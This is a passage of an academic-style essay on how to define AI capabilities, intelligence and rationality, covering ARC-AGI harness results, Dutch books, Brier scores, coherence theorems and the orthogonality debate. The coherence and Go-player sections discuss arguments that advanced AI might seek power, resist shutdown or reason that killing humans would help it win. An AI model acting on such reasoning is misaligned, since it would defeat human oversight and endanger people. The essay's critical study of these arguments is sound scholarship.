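The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin begin with what they take to be engineers' working definition of a capability. A model can do a task if there are background conditions in which it does the task reliably. These conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities, and any software around the model. On this definition, if a model gets sums wrong with one prompt but reliably gets them right when told to reason step by step, it could do them all along.

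This definition is flawed because a model can be reliably right by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A more realistic case is BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words.

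Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, based on the old idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their account, a model has a capability if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when the best explanation of its output is that it was trying to do the task.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that doesn't require a will or a desire. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" shouldn't. A model that always answers 57 fails the first part of the test, and one that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. Evaluators should discard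 outputs that fail the test and look for reliable success among the rest.

On this analysis, a model that refuses to write a scam email hasn't shown that it can't write one, because it didn't try. Gemini, however, was trying when it built its towers if other readings would have led it to arrange the blocks differently. In that case, its failures count against it under those conditions, but it would still have the capability if some other prompt led it to succeed.

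Discarding the outputs where a model didn't try can make it look more capable than it is. A model that tries on only three of 1,000 questions and gets all three right has a perfect record, but it may have tried only the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution in such cases. Their behavioural test also can't distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same outputs.

Saying that a model can "reliably" solve a problem requires a threshold for its success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's chance of solving a problem within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny threshold $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold $\delta$, the model counts as having the capability. Between the two, it sometimes succeeds. A larger budget can move a problem across a threshold. A model with a 1% chance per attempt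 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This is valuable if a computer can check the answers, but much less so if a person has to find the right one.

Comparisons between people and machines raise the same difficulty. Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Tiredness or distraction can spoil performance. Psychologists similarly separate people's typical performance from their best. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers neglect the distinction between competence and performance when they compare human and machine behaviour. A machine that fails where people succeed may lack the competence, or it may face an obstacle that people don't.

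Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under similar constraints. For example, a slight alteration to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake one animal for another, while people, who usually have as long as they like to look, see nothing wrong. Some of these alterations also mislead people who see the picture for less than a tenth of a second, so the different results may not reflect a deep difference in how people and machines see.

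### What a system could learn

A newborn baby can't speak, however it is prompted, but it has a potential for language that a rabbit lacks. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

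José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, who work on measuring the abilities of machines, define a potential ability by how quickly and how probably a system would acquire it. A yes-or-no definition would be nearly useless for computers, because a general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory and so would have the potential for almost everything. Speed and probability do distinguish between systems, but they depend on what the system is likely to encounter. For example, whether a child soon speaks Finnish depends on whether they grow up hearing it.

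The AI researcher François Chollet makes learning the whole of intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He thinks that skill at a particular task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

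$T$ ranges over the tasks in a stated scope, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill to reach, and $\omega_T$ is a weight for how much the task matters. $C$ is a curriculum, a course of experience that brings the system to $\theta_T$, and $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum.

The important part is the fraction $GD/(P + E)$. $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the best explanation of the training examples leaves out. $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system started with. $E$ is the amount of relevant information it gained from experience, on the same scale. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a $GD$ of 0.5, and both need 0.4 from experience. If the first starts with 0.1 of the solution, its fraction is $0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1$. If the second starts with 0.6, its fraction is $0.5/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5$. The first is twice as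 intelligent by this measure, although both are equally skilled.

Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. His ARC-AGI benchmarks are a practical substitute. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games with no stated rules or goal. The games require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, which is meant to keep differences in priors small.

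AI systems have improved very quickly on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry solved 91.25% the next year, and that three other teams passed 85%. When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software designed by OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2% (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

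ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet's formula includes, so a system can get a perfect score on the benchmark without getting one on the formula. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier Astra model, at its best, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The number of actions measures experience within the game, but the formula also divides by $P$, which includes what the model brought from training on a vast amount of text. The result shows that Astra learns new games from very little play, but it leaves $P$ unknown. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

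These games also make it hard to distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn each game by testing guesses about its rules and saving the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Nobody trains the model's parameters on the test games. If we define the policy as the model's parameters, the policy stays the same while the agents learn, and the files give it a more useful history. Playing a new game is therefore both something the agents could learn and something the model can already do under the right conditions.

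### The objection from unlimited help

If any conditions count as favourable, every system has every capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks each word at random. Given enough attempts, and someone to pick out the correct one, it will produce a proof of any provable theorem. A weak model can pass any examination if the prompt contains the answers. With unlimited retraining, developers could replace all of the model's original parameters.

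*OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists an April 2026 entry from ARC Prize itself, the "Human Intelligence Harness". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and handles its inputs, memory and tools. This one had "maximum human intelligence" built into it and scored 95.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC Prize's own tests that spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The harness's score mostly reflects what people knew, so it doesn't show that AI could already play the games.

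The test for trying catches some of these cases. Suppose a prompt includes a sheet listing the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers. The model's answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it seems to be adding. But if someone alters the sheet so that 23 and 34 make 58, and the model then answers 58, it was only copying from the sheet.

The same test would count against a model that plays a board game well from a written copy of the rules, because changing the rules would change its moves. Yet nobody can play an unfamiliar game without learning the rules. The test shows that a model depends on help, but people still have to decide whether that help is legitimate.

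The best response to the objection is to make the help part of the claim. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, does this for tasks in which one step depends on earlier ones. It defines the capability of a model on a step $X$ as

$$Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a)),$$

the probability of success when researchers set the help, $A$, to a chosen state. They can supply nothing, the correct results of the earlier steps, or false ones. In the garage question from *AgentCoMa*, this would mean asking for the total with no hint, with a correct list of the electrical items, or with a list that wrongly includes the hammers. The three probabilities can differ widely, and each answers a different question about the model.

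Cost can go into the definition in the same way. If $H$ is the set of permitted kinds of help and $c$ is the budget, then

$$\text{potential}(\pi; H, c) = \max_{h \in H,\ \text{cost}(h) \le c} V_h^\pi,$$

where $V_h^\pi$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ with help $h$. If $H$ includes everything and the budget has no limit, every system gets the maximum score and the claim is empty. If $H$ includes only the conditions of ordinary use, the potential capability is the same as the realised capability. The useful claims lie in between. "This model can do it with any prompt of under 200 words, in ten attempts" is one that somebody could show to be false.

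Retraining fits the formula if $h$ includes the training that turns one policy into another, but the budget must then cover the data and computing time. Frieder comes close to stating all the formula's terms. The agents scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours, without internet access or training on the test games.

The budget should also include the work of finding the help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a score of 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at a cost of $2,986. Anyone can study those games in advance, so the listed cost may leave out a good deal of human effort. One way to check how much the help contributed is to give it to a much weaker model. If that model scores equally well, the help accounts for most of the result.

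### GPT-6 Astra at three levels of help

In July 2026, OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3 for a system that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that one setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other enabled compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

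ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. Three of the results, all on games that aren't public, were:

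| Permitted help | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low effort, standard harness | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Maximum effort, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Maximum effort, provider adapter | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The claim that GPT-6 Astra can play these games is mostly false judging by the results in the first row, but true judging by those in the last. The adapter contains no information about the games and mainly returns the model's own earlier reasoning to it, so the 98.6% result is much better evidence of what the model can do than the Human Intelligence Harness could provide.

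The best of the three results was also the cheapest, even though the model had more help. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) with the adapter, probably because it didn't have to work the same things out again. More help doesn't always improve the score. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, twice its score at low effort. The formula therefore takes the best result from the permitted help instead of assuming that the most help is best.

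The value of one kind of help can also depend on another. Across all the effort settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Someone who tested effort only in the standard harness would not see that it matters much less with the adapter.

It's unclear which harness is fairer to the model in Firestone's sense. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. A third harness let Astra write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and planning programs. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, much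 as Barack and Jaegle would.

Costs are no easier to compare. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. It estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Either figure could be the human cost, depending on whether the budget covers people's time or only their energy.

Barack and Jaegle would go further and say that intelligence can't be compared at all between different agents in different contexts. The December results Faisal reported suggest this is too strong. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 70.3% to 49.8% in the standard harness, and by 100% to 97.5% when each had a provider adapter. The size of the lead depends heavily on the harness, but Astra is ahead in both. If the order had reversed between harnesses, neither model would have been simply better at the games,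 and a buyer would have had to choose based on the harness they planned to use.

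## Epistemic and instrumental rationality

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure how well it played, but not whether its guesses about the rules fitted the evidence it had, or whether it chose moves because they would help it win. The first question is about epistemic rationality, which Yudkowsky defines in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs". The second is about instrumental rationality, which he defines as "systematically achieving your values". Probability theory sets the standard for beliefs, and decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, sets the standard for choices. The word "systematically" excludes luck, as "tendency" does in the definition of intelligence.

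Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) report in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that AI research has no unified definition of a rational agent. They link epistemic rationality to a system's internal reasoning, and practical rationality (roughly what Yudkowsky calls instrumental) to its behaviour. Researchers usually assess behaviour because it is easier to observe.

### Coherence and evidence

Beliefs can meet one standard of epistemic rationality and fail another. The least demanding standard is coherence, which only requires beliefs to fit one another. Yudkowsky's example of a failure of coherence is a person who thinks Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz at all. If Bill is an accountant who plays jazz, then he plays jazz, so being a jazz-playing accountant can't be the more likely of the two.

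The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. If she values two tickets at 60p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't, a bookmaker can sell her both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20p whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the Dutch book theorem shows that one exists for anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

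The theorem alone doesn't show that Ann is irrational. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) explains that the argument also needs a premise, Ramsey's thesis, that connects degrees of belief to the bets a person should accept. The expected utility objection targets this premise. If Ann weighs the first ticket using both of her beliefs, her expected gain is $0.6 \times 40 - 0.6 \times 60 = -12$ pence, so she should refuse it. She would pay at most 50p for either ticket, and two tickets at 50p each cost exactly what they return, so the bookmaker gains nothing even though her beliefs are still incoherent.

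Coherent beliefs can also be stuck. Bayes' rule describes how they should respond to evidence, by giving the probability of a hypothesis $H$ once the evidence $E$ is in:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that a car's battery is failing. A tester shows a red light for 90% of failing batteries and for 15% of good ones, and this time it shows red:

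$$P(\text{failing} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.30} = 0.6.$$

A second red light, from a tester whose errors are independent of the first one's, would raise the figure to 90%. A mechanic who stayed at 20% throughout, and put the chance of a good battery at 80%, could be coherent at every moment but would have ignored the evidence. The rule doesn't supply the starting figure, so someone who began at 2% could update correctly and still reach only about 11% after the first red light.

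### Calibration and honest forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration can take little skill. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster, who announces 50% on half of the days and 10% on the other half, is also calibrated. Both would get a perfect score on a test of calibration alone, although the second knows more about the weather.

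The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Over many days, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.17.

This score also rewards honesty. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster announces the probability $q$. The expected score is

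$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2.$$

The 0.21 comes from chance, and no forecast can remove it. The second term is the penalty for forecasting anything other than 70%. A forecast of 70% therefore has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 50% or 90% has an expected score of 0.25. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe.

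Plausible alternatives can fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the difference between forecast and result, without squaring. A forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Forecasters who cared about their scores would learn to exaggerate. A proper rule removes that incentive, but it doesn't make forecasters better informed. Someone who believes the chance is 90% will report 90%, and will do worse on average than someone with a more accurate estimate.

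Brier scores also provide an argument for coherence that doesn't involve a bookmaker. Ann's two forecasts of 60% have a total score of 0.52 whether it rains or not, because one is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6. Two forecasts of 50% would have scored 0.50 in either case. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens. So even if Ann refuses to bet, her forecasts are less accurate than they could have been.

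### Preferences and expected utility

Instrumental rationality starts from what an agent prefers. A utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers, and the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes. This looks like the expected score from earlier, but here the numbers come from the agent's own preferences and the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. Imagine that the man with the heart condition cares only about years of life, and that a misprinted hospital leaflet puts the risk of death from the bypass at 50% instead of 8%. By his lights the operation offers $0.5 \times 15 = 7.5$ years and staying at home offers 10, so he refuses. He has chosen well given his beliefs, although on the real odds the operation was worth 13.8 years. Nor were his beliefs irrational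 if he had good reason to trust the leaflet.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a function exists. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes may depend on chance, and proved that an agent's preferences match the ranking by expected utility for some $U$ if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
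- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when each is mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

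Cyclic preferences violate transitivity. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lima, and Lima to Rome, and will pay £5 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Rome. A travel agent exchanges it for a ticket to Lima, then Lima for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome. She now has the ticket she started with and is £15 poorer, and the agent can repeat the exchanges. Theorists call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign Rome a higher number than Oslo, Oslo a higher number than Lima, and Lima a higher number than Rome.

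### What coherence arguments prove

Writers on AI safety have often drawn a much larger conclusion from such cases. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. They argue that advanced AI systems won't choose dominated strategies, so they will maximise expected utility, and may therefore seek power and resist being shut down.

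The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, and an agent with perfectly coherent beliefs could still have disorderly preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, showing that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

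Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would make her prefer that pile. But she may well still have no preference. In that case she has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Making her choose won't reveal whether she is indifferent or has a gap, because she could pick arbitrarily in either case.

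There is a money pump for gaps too. She owns the egg and trades it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. Then she trades the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She now has something strictly worse than what she started with. But her preferences never required these trades, and Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss, which is to never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses the egg minus a dollar because she has already given up the egg, and she keeps the album, which doesn't go against any of her preferences.

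The same policy would protect the traveller's money only by making her act against a preference. Once she has given up Rome for Lima, it requires her to refuse Oslo because she likes Oslo less than Rome, even though she prefers Oslo to Lima. Thornley's proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences therefore assumes that strict preferences are transitive. It also assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades are coming. If the agent doesn't know, its losses may be due to ignorance rather than a fault in its preferences.

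One commenter replied with a theorem, which they took to show that coherence theorems do exist. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for every move from one possible world to another, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Giving the agent a price for every move also assumes completeness, as the commenter had acknowledged.

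Another critic said that *There are no coherence theorems* was like denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's theorem has assumptions. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't affect the substance, on which Thornley and the first commenter largely agreed by the end. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up by another writer, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

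Thornley seems right about what matters for predictions about AI. An agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences, provided it remembers what it has turned down. The arguments for the other three axioms are also weaker than they look. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. The commenter added that coherence arguments can't show that a system will have goals in the first place. An agent indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every axiom, since its utility function can give them all the same number.

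### The confident player and the idle observer

Believing something false can serve a person's goals. Suppose a tennis player has a 50% chance of winning a match if he judges his chances correctly, but a 60% chance if he is convinced that he has a 95% chance, because he then plays more boldly. The false belief worsens his expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.36, but he is better off with it if he wants to win more than he wants to be right. The goal can also be comfort. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber, 2013) describes a grieving mother who aims to believe that her son was a good person, whether or not he was.

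The opposite case is an accurate observer with no goals. A hypothetical example is a program that uses seismometer readings to estimate the probability of an earthquake in the next hour. It updates by Bayes' rule, and its forecasts are well calibrated and have excellent Brier scores. It has no preference about whether an earthquake happens or whether its forecasts are right. Accuracy may matter a great deal to the people who installed the program, but it is not a goal of the program itself. The program has a high degree of epistemic rationality, but its instrumental rationality is at best trivial because it has no goals that one action could serve better than another.

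### Kelly's critique

Some philosophers would deny that the second case is possible. They hold that epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality, namely choosing good means to the goal of having true beliefs. W. V. Quine called the theory of how people ought to form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking". On this view, a program that doesn't have the goal of having true beliefs can't be epistemically rational, however accurate it is.

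The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued against this view in 2003. Instrumental reasons depend on a person's goals, so someone who doesn't want to go to Rome has no instrumental reason to buy the ticket. Reasons to believe don't seem to depend on goals in this way. Kelly gives the example of trying not to find out how a film ends before seeing it. In a later version by Charles Côté-Bouchard, Max has missed the last episode of a series and plans to watch the repeat after work. A colleague who assumes Max has seen it shouts that one of the characters died. Max wanted not to know, and believing it serves none of his goals and spoils his evening. He still has good reason to believe it, because someone who watched the episode told him.

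Adam Leite replied on behalf of the instrumentalists that evidence can support a claim without giving a person reason to believe it. The evidence supports the claim that the character dies, but Max has no reason to believe it unless one of his goals gives him one. Kelly answered that it would then be perfectly natural to say "I have overwhelming evidence that it's true, but I have no reason to think that it's true", which sounds like a contradiction.

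Brössel and colleagues have a better reply. On their account, an instrumental reason exists whenever a means would serve an end, even for people who don't have that end. If a lottery ticket costs less than its expected winnings, there is a financial reason to buy it, even for a monk who has no interest in money. Likewise, the colleague's outburst gives Max a reason to believe that the character died, relative to the goal of believing the truth about it. Max doesn't have this goal, so the reason doesn't bind him. Kelly's odd sentence sounds like a contradiction because people assume, unless told otherwise, that everyone in a conversation is aiming at the truth.

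This explains the examples well, but Brössel and colleagues concede much to Kelly by agreeing that whether Max's belief is epistemically rational depends on his evidence and not on his goals. They call the relation between evidence and truth instrumental, regardless of who cares about truth. Yudkowsky defines instrumental rationality in terms of one's own values, and in that sense epistemic and instrumental rationality remain separate. Truth then resembles a metric that an observer can use to judge the earthquake program without attributing any goal to it.

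Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, tries to keep reasons for belief tied to the believer's own goals. Being healthy helps with nearly everything people want to do, so they have reasons to eat vegetables even if they never think about their health. Respecting evidence is useful in the same way. Even Max has ordinary reasons to believe his colleague, who would be hurt or annoyed if he refused. Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, argues for this kind of view on the grounds that believing in line with the evidence is useful, and it would be an odd coincidence if people also had a separate reason to do it.

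The difficult case is an imaginary Max whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no epistemic reasons, so he is neither epistemically rational nor irrational when he ignores what he heard. Most philosophers disagree, and Willoughby thinks they are overextending a rule of thumb that works for nearly every real person. His explanation is plausible for humans, since perhaps nobody has ever had just one goal. But a program with no goals is easy to imagine and may be easy to build. If it raised its estimate of the chance of an earthquake when the ground was still, people would say it was responding wrongly to the evidence, and they wouldn't need to find out first what its goals were.

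### Ways to separate rationality from intelligence

One way to distinguish rationality from intelligence is to define rationality as meeting a norm and intelligence as scoring well. The two criteria can favour different systems. Suppose there is an 80% chance of rain. One system announces 50% for rain and 50% for no rain, which is coherent and has an average expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another announces 85% and 25%, which is incoherent because the forecasts add up to 110%, but its average expected score is about 0.16. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some coherent pair, here 80% and 20%, would do better than the second system's forecasts, but not that a particular coherent system will announce such a pair.

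Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models look irrational partly because people evaluate them by metrics that differ from the goals they were trained for. As with Gemini's towers, a low score on such a metric isn't enough to show that a model is instrumentally irrational.

A different proposal divides an agent into a part that produces information and a part that uses it to reach beliefs and decisions. Intelligence is then the quality of the first part, and rationality the quality of the second. This fits Gemini, which noted that it should take several measurements but didn't take them. It also fits the system that answered all 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. That system is intelligent by this standard, and it is also irrational if it was trying to answer correctly.

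Testers see only a system's final output. A wrong answer may mean that the system failed to work something out, or that it worked it out but ignored the result when choosing what to do. In a program with separate modules for calculation and choice, an engineer could inspect the output of each. In a neural network the two may not be cleanly separated, and calculation itself involves choice, since the system has to use information to decide what to calculate next.

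In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", that is, for finding good means to whatever ends an agent has. This more or less equates intelligence with instrumental rationality, except that a system can have the capacity without using it. A system that was very good at instrumental reasoning but seldom did any would be intelligent in Bostrom's sense but would often choose badly.

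Bostrom adopts this usage to state the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, says that the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better. It keeps "intelligence" only because the word is well established.

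### Müller and Cannon's Go player

Müller and Cannon (2021) criticise these connotations in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises only by reading "intelligence" as general intelligence (a human-like range of abilities taken much further) in the first and as instrumental intelligence (skill in reaching a given goal) in the second. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

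They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligence with the same abilities should be able to do so too, which makes orthogonality doubtful. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence instead, orthogonality is not in doubt, but the danger is harder to explain. Go programs play far better than people but threaten nobody, because their computations cover only the game.

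To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think about the wider world. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the program can have under the standard argument, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Under the same argument, it supposedly can't have other thoughts, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a program that can work out that the off switch is relevant couldn't also work out that its goal needs reconsidering.

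Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but it would need some standard for comparing that goal with others. A machine whose final goal is to have more paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips. It almost never would, so the machine would keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offers $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

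On the list of thoughts, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can consider any claim that people can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false, and a superintelligent program would reject it.

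This last step seems too quick, because Müller and Cannon presumably didn't mean wins at Go. The program could also understand the claim as people do, agree that killing everyone is terrible by human standards, and carry on. Häggström's argument doesn't require the program to be ignorant of ethics. It could have accurate beliefs about what people value, which is a matter of epistemic rationality, and still have no preference that those beliefs would help it satisfy.

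Müller and Cannon's own illustration also supports Häggström. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general takes a wider view, but sacrificing a battle to win the war is still ordinary instrumental reasoning. She would show the kind of reflection that worries Müller and Cannon only if she asked whether the war was worth winning.

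The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that another goal was worthier and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to maximise paperclips. This defends the thesis by definition, but leaves open whether any system that people build will have a fixed final goal. Häggström doubts that humans have final goals.

The remaining disagreement is about how moral knowledge affects an agent. Dung observes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of orthogonality has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume is right, the Go program could learn every moral truth and still have winning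 at Go as its only final goal.

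## Rationality with limited time and computation

By the standard of expected utility, a program whose only goal is to win at Go should always play the move that gives it the best chance of winning. No program can do this in practice, because the calculation is far too long. A Go board has 361 points, so there are about 16.7 billion ways to play the first four moves, and a game can last more than 200 moves. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) notes that even chess is too large for this calculation, although a chessboard is a tiny, fully visible piece of the world with known rules.

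Ideal beliefs are equally unattainable. A full set of probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions must cover $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) combinations of answers, more than any computer could store. Practical programs rely on the assumption that most of the questions have no direct bearing on one another, which is sometimes false.

Thinking also takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the pedestrian clear isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

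### The right move, too late

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has looked for a standard of rationality that real systems could meet. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, describes four candidates, which Russell discussed again in his 1997 paper *Rationality and Intelligence*.

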